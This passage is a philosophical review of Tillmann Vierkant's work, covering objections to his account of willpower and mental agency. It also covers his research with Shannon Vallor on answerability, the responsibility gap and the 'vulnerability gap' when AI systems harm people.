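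This is persuasive against Karl, who accepts that willpower would be enough, but less persuasive as an account of why people are responsible for their feelings. Hieronymi (2013) argues in *Reflection and Responsibility* that we should not model the control behind responsibility on our control over ordinary objects. Going to therapy looks very much like that kind of control. Shoemaker (2022) reports in *Empathic Control?* that many philosophers now think we control some of the attitudes we are responsible for through evaluative judgement, if we control them at all. On this view, Karl could be responsible even if no therapist could help him.

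### Objections and replies

Three philosophers commented on the book in a 2023 symposium on the Brains Blog. Andrada, in *Tinkering extended minds*, questions the distinction between directly forming a belief and indirectly influencing one. She suggests that forming a belief may only feel different because it is automatic, or may just be faster. She also suspects that the distinction leaves a core of "real" thinking inside the head and limits everything outside to a managerial role.

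Vierkant replies that the difference is in what a person can decide. We form a belief when the evidence passes some threshold, and we cannot decide whether a given piece of evidence is enough. Someone might condition himself to believe in God, as Pascal recommended, but he would not be basing the belief on evidence that God exists. This part of the reply succeeds. Whether a person needs a second or an hour to see that the answer is 13,281, she cannot choose to believe something else.

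He admits "a kernel of truth" in her other point. He replies that one can accept an involuntary last step without thinking it the most important one, and that Clark also gives the brain a privileged role. This shows that he privileges the brain no more than Clark, a leading defender of extended cognition, does. But his account still has the core that Andrada describes, because it leaves the final judgement where critics of extended cognition would put it.

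Andrada also worries that calling external self-control "indirect" revives the old ideal of the stoic who resists by thought alone. Vierkant has a good answer, since he considers silent rehearsal just as indirect as the ropes. Although Andrada would like to call both direct, she and Vierkant agree that neither is superior in this respect.

Rimkevicius has the opposite concern in *Freedom of a Tinker*. He thinks resisting in one's head is special because it is what people ordinarily mean by willpower, it can be done anywhere, and it lets a person stay open to reasons for giving in, in case those reasons turn out to be better. Vierkant grants that internal ties may leave people more flexible, but says this is only because they are weaker than rope.

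His reply shows that rehearsal and ropes involve the same kind of agency, but not that they are equally admirable. A person who really listens to the case for giving in, and still holds out, does more than tie herself loosely. Vierkant could say that her listening is evaluative and only her holding out is willpower. But then Rimkevicius admires the combination of the two, and Odysseus, once tied, cannot act on any better reason he hears. Ordinary usage may not settle the matter either. Neuroscience News' *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control* reports a study finding that people need willpower even to carry out strategies for avoiding temptation.

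Rimkevicius and Vierkant have little disagreement left about choice. Rimkevicius suggests that the word "choice" covers several stages of making up one's mind, including getting a hunch, tinkering with one's thoughts and settling the question, and Vierkant agrees.

Rimkevicius also argues that the book implies we are less free than we thought. We used to think that people who rely on tricks are less free than people with willpower, so if willpower is much like a trick, we should lower our estimate of everyone's freedom. Vierkant replies with a comparison from Daniel Dennett, that nobody decides love is unreal on learning that Cupid does not shoot arrows. Likewise, if the freedom we imagined never made sense, we have not lost it but only learned what freedom could be.

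The comparison works against someone who expected direct voluntary control over belief. But Rimkevicius starts from the more ordinary thought that tricks deserve less credit, which is coherent. A stronger reply was available in the 2014 paper. If willpower and tricks are alike, that is as much a reason to raise our opinion of tricks as to lower our opinion of willpower, and this is how Vierkant reasons about Karl.

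Huang uses the feedback loop to argue against the book. To write down 11,650, a person must first intend to, and that intention depends on beliefs she did not choose, such as the belief that writing will help. Each intentional act in the loop follows from something involuntary, so Huang concludes that freedom does not enter at any point and that passivity seems to extend to the active part of thinking.

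Vierkant accepts most of this. He says he never meant to claim that people have full voluntary control over their thinking, and that the loop contains no libertarian freedom, which requires that earlier causes do not fix our choices. But the ability to tinker gives humans far more control over their minds than any other known creature has. He thinks this may partly explain why it makes more sense to hold humans responsible than to hold animals responsible.

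Vierkant is right that freedom need not enter at one particular point. A person can multiply 233 by 57 by carrying out a series of steps, even though no single step does the whole multiplication. He has less to offer someone who believes that a free act must ultimately begin with the agent. He says that agency would "peter out" in passive intention formation unless something like evaluative control exists, and his book leaves open whether it does. The comparison with animals is also less sharp than it looks, because his 2018 article uses macaques to show how simple the control of one's own thinking can be. If monkeys have a little of this control, humans differ from them in degree, and he still has to say how much of it responsibility requires.

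## From human agency to responsibility for AI

In his work on AI, Vierkant partly answers the question of how much control responsibility requires. He and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argue that people can be responsible with less knowledge and control of their own actions than philosophers have traditionally demanded, provided they can learn from how others respond to them. They therefore have an unusual view of what goes wrong when an AI system causes harm.

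### Making Systems Answer

Vallor and Vierkant worked on Making Systems Answer, an Edinburgh project about who should answer for the decisions of AI systems. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant* (2021) lists Vallor as principal investigator and Vierkant as a team member, along with Michael Rovatsos and Nadin Kokciyan from informatics and Nayha Sethi, who works on law and medicine. Dilara Keküllüoğlu and Louise Hatherall also took part.

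The project ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 October 2024, four months longer than planned. It was part of a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems paid for by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The University of Edinburgh's record of the project, *Making Systems Answer*, lists three UKRI sums totalling £699,602, while another university page gives the grant as just over £559,000. Both figures are probably right, because the smaller is 80% of the larger, and British research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost.

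The team's central idea was answerability, which means being open to demands to justify one's conduct to the people it affects, and responding to those demands. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper by all seven members, illustrates the need for it with a real case. Kathryn, who has endometriosis, was taking opioids for it in hospital when a member of staff told her, without saying why, that she would get no more. The hospital used a commercial system that estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction from data such as how many prescriptions they have had. Kathryn had a high score because the system had counted her sick dogs' medication as hers.

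She could not make anyone explain, apologise or put things right. It was not even clear whom to ask, because the hospital was using another company's product, and the data came from pharmacies, other healthcare providers and the state.

The team proposed a "mediator agent", a chatbot that would first explain the decision to someone like Kathryn and let her correct any wrong information. It could then ask the organisation to change the decision, and finally help the two sides agree on a remedy, such as compensation or a promise to alter the algorithm. It would refer anything it couldn't handle to a human. In the team's demonstration, Kathryn reports the error, the chatbot connects her to a hospital representative, and the hospital checks her record and restarts the treatment. The demonstration assumes that the hospital will answer, but getting an answer was the difficulty in the real case.

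In *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (2025), Hatherall and Sethi analysed four focus groups with professionals and members of the public to study what answers people want. Each group had eight participants, according to a project poster by Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. Hatherall and Sethi found that answers help in some contexts, and that people often need to know what a system will do in future and how an organisation has built its values into the system.

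The whole team then wrote *Making Systems Answer: A Practitioner's Handbook for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2025). The University of Edinburgh describes it as a practical guide for organisations, and says the team hopes it will encourage government and industry to use AI more responsibly.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He was thinking of machines that act with little supervision and learn from their surroundings, so even their designers cannot fully predict what they will do.

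Philosophers have usually held that people are responsible for something only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. The makers and operators of a learning machine may meet neither condition. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it has no moral understanding. Yet Matthias thought it offends our sense of justice if nobody is responsible for a serious harm.

An obvious reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for what it does. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) explain in *Find the Gap* that the usual answer is that such a machine may be safer on average than the alternative, so refusing to use it could also cause harm. The law can fill part of the gap by fining a company. But if a driverless car drove through a camp of homeless people to avoid a traffic jam, a fine without moral blame would probably not satisfy the victims.

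Kathryn's case does not fit Matthias's diagnosis well. The mistake was easy to understand once someone looked for it, and somebody could have corrected the record. She had no one who would answer to her. Vallor and Vierkant do not discuss her case, but it is a good one to try their argument on.

### Knowledge and control

Vallor and Vierkant call the two traditional conditions, knowledge and control, a red herring. They argue that if lacking either were enough to remove responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense either, because people routinely lack both. Stereotypes, hunger and tiredness influence decisions without the person noticing. When people explain why they did something, they may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with it.

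Some of this evidence comes from the 2022 review of unconscious influences that Vierkant wrote with Liad Mudrik and others. It described, for example, an experiment in which people donated more after words about helping others were shown too briefly for them to notice. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute such findings, and claim only that knowledge and control cannot fully explain how people become responsible.

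"Red herring" is still too strong. A hungry doctor who refuses a patient opioids usually knows that she is refusing them, even if she is wrong about why, whereas the maker of a learning system may not know that the system has refused anyone anything. Vallor and Vierkant accept that AI can make such problems worse. Their comparison with people supports the more modest claim that ignorance and limited control are not peculiar to AI and do not always rule out responsibility. *Hidden Risks* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that AI could cause a different harm, leaving people unable to make sense of what has happened to them, even if all problems of opacity were solved.

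### Responsibility as a skill

Vallor and Vierkant need another justification for holding people responsible, and find it in the agency cultivation view of Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer. This view builds on the work of P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father. P. F. Strawson began with the emotions people feel about how others treat them, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. He called these reactive attitudes, and thought that people normally cannot avoid feeling them or being their target.

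Vargas and McGeer add that these attitudes help to make people responsible. Vallor and Vierkant compare being a responsible agent to being a good mountain biker, because it takes constant practice. It also takes feedback from other people. A doctor who sees how betrayed a patient feels after a wrong diagnosis may become more careful, or start checking her guesses with a colleague, even if she never finds out why she made the mistake. On this view, the main justification for blame is its effect on future conduct. The person must be able to improve, but does not need full self-knowledge or control.

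The view gives a reason, missing from *Willenshandlungen*, to believe that holding people responsible can be fair even if they have less conscious control than they think. This connection is an interpretation, and Vierkant does not draw it himself.

A common worry about justifying blame by its effects is that blaming the wrong person might sometimes be useful. Vallor and Vierkant guard against this by requiring that the harm involve the person's own agency in some appropriate way. But they say little about what counts as appropriate, which is hard to decide when dozens of people helped to build a system.

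At first sight, agency cultivation suits AI well. The people who design, sell and use a system can answer to those it harms, even if they are not to blame and cannot fully explain what happened. If a friend lends you her car and a passing driver scrapes it while it is safely parked, you have done nothing wrong, but you still owe her an account of what you saw and help reporting it to the police. Similarly, the people behind an AI system may owe an apology, a remedy or a change of practice.

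Vallor and Vierkant do not think the machine itself could become responsible. They reject D. L. Gogoshin's argument that reliably following moral norms would be enough to make a robot responsible. Engineers can improve a machine's behaviour, but the machine does not understand the reasons for the improvement. We could likewise steer an asteroid away from the Earth, but nobody would call the asteroid a responsible agent.

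### The vulnerability gap

Resentment can only improve people it can affect. A doctor who harms a patient may feel shame and guilt, and may lose her reputation or her job. Vallor and Vierkant call this vulnerability, and they think that people are responsible to one another because each is vulnerable to what the other does. With an AI system, the patient is just as vulnerable, but the software feels nothing and resentment mostly can't affect the people behind it. This imbalance is the vulnerability gap.

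To show that it matters more than knowledge or control, they compare three versions of a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled:

- **A doctor makes the mistake.** She cannot say why she missed the right diagnosis, but there is no doubt that she must answer for it.
- **An AI system makes the mistake.** The patient uploaded her test results herself. A medic checks samples of the system's output, as part of a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear whether any of them owes her an answer.
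- **A medic's own invention makes the mistake.** He built the system and runs it alone. He may have no idea why it went wrong, but he is clearly the one who must answer.

Nobody understands the mistake in any of the three cases, so ignorance cannot explain why the second is different. Vallor and Vierkant attribute the difference to "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them stands in the right relation to the person harmed. The comparison works less well for control. The lone inventor decided by himself to build the system and offer it to patients, so he had far more control than any member of the team. A defender of the traditional view could say that he must answer because he had that control.

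Kathryn was in much the same position as the second patient. If a doctor had misread her notes, she could have confronted him, and his embarrassment might have led him to check the next patient's record more carefully. But the staff member who gave her the news may have had no part in calculating the score. The software company and whoever was responsible for how the dogs' prescriptions were filed had probably never heard of her. None of them was likely to learn anything from her distress.

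Vallor and Vierkant describe a similar problem at airports. A desk agent faces angry passengers whose flights an automated system has cancelled, but she can do little except point them to an app. She is fully exposed to their anger, which does no good because she did not cause the problem and cannot solve it. They add that the arrangement also wrongs the agent, since it stops her from acting well when the situation calls for it. The example suggests that vulnerability is not all that is missing, because the person who faces the complaint must also have the power to change something.

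Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that large companies and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI. They argue that AI adds to it by breaking up single acts as well as dividing work among more people. For example, an artist who uses an image generator writes a prompt and picks a result, but the software makes many of the choices in between. They say that artists who would be ashamed to be caught copying a colleague seem unmoved when the tool has done the copying. Their evidence is online discussion, and they cite no study that measures the effect.

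The argument also raises a doubt about the team's own chatbot. Vallor and Vierkant criticise the philosopher Daniel Tigard for treating answers mainly as an exchange of information, which leaves out the emotions. A chatbot that deals with complaints could shield a hospital's staff from the reactions they need to face. The best defence of the design is that people still decide whether to change a decision, but that defence would be much weaker if most complaints ended at the explanation stage.

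### Talks and further research

Vierkant presented the argument in Edinburgh in February 2024 under the title *Find the Gap*, and at a conference in Grenoble that July as *Why the vulnerability gap is the real challenge to responsible AI*. On 11 November 2025 he gave two talks in Prague, at the invitation of CETE-P, a centre for environmental and technology ethics.

The first was a seminar called "Problems with Responsible AI: Vulnerability, Explainability and Mindshaping". According to CETE-P's summary, he argued that identifying who caused a harm is not enough to establish responsibility, because the person must also be able to respond to a moral challenge, learn from it and repair the damage. He also discussed the users of AI, who usually have no part in how a system develops its behaviour and so are badly placed to justify it or promise that it will change. Kathryn's doctors, for example,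 could have apologised for relying on the score but could hardly have promised her a better one.

Mindshaping is the process by which people shape one another's minds through shared norms. The word appears only in the seminar's title, and the summary does not explain how Vierkant used it. It would fit McGeer's claim that people keep up their moral skills by noticing how others respond to them, though this is an interpretation. Vierkant's public lecture the same evening, "Doc Brown, AI and the Responsibility Gap", covered answering for past harm and committing to do better. He suggested that the lack of vulnerability may be the most significant gap.

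Vierkant and Vallor also supervise Harry Weir-McAndrew's doctoral project on the subject, due to run from September 2024 to August 2028. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, the project examines whether the gap leads to "technomoral alienation", in which people lose sight of the human origins of the harm technology does to them. It is also meant to produce advice for policymakers and companies, which *Find the Gap* left for later work.

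### Is there a gap at all?

Champagne (2025) reports that Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are a problem. Vallor and Vierkant would disagree, because they think that when nobody answers for harm, people lose trust in one another and stop learning from their mistakes.

Vallor and Vierkant consider a possible solution from the philosopher Mandi Astola, who suggests that groups should cultivate good character, as individuals do, and worry less about blame for the past. They reply that an AI system often has no single group behind it, since different organisations build and use it. They add that even in a well-meaning company, an employee may be able to offer only a sincere apology. This second point is weaker, because a company of really good character would presumably give its staff the power to help.

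Maximilian Kiener sees almost the opposite problem, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him.

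When AI causes harm, many people may be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software makes it speed up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that each of them must answer for the whole crash, because the other's involvement is no excuse. But when many people are involved, making them all answer is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

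Kiener does not discuss *Find the Gap*, but his lorry driver example is a problem for it. Vallor and Vierkant say that nobody on the AI team stands in the right relation to the patient, because she had not trusted any of them with her care. But the driver and the child's family were also strangers until the accident, and he still owes them an answer, so causing a harm can apparently create the relation. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that the driver knows what he has done and cannot escape it, whereas an engineer may never hear of the patient. This explains why the engineer is unlikely to answer, but it does not show that she has no duty to.

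The two views are easier to combine than their titles suggest, because several people may owe Kathryn an answer even if none of them is in a position to hear her complaint and learn from it. They disagree more clearly about emotion. Kiener thinks a fair system for giving such answers would leave little need for blame unless it uncovered a fault. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that people would improve without the pressure of resentment and shame.

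Kiener also suggests holding people answerable if they volunteer. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), he asked whether people could take responsibility for harm by AI simply by declaring that they do. In the 2024 article, he adds that volunteers give others permission to hold them answerable, which avoids the injustice of singling someone out. Vallor and Vierkant object that the 2022 proposal does not fully explain why it matters who takes responsibility. If a hospital volunteered to answer Kathryn, she would know whom to ask, but Vallor and Vierkant would still want to know whether the person who replied could change how the hospital uses the score.
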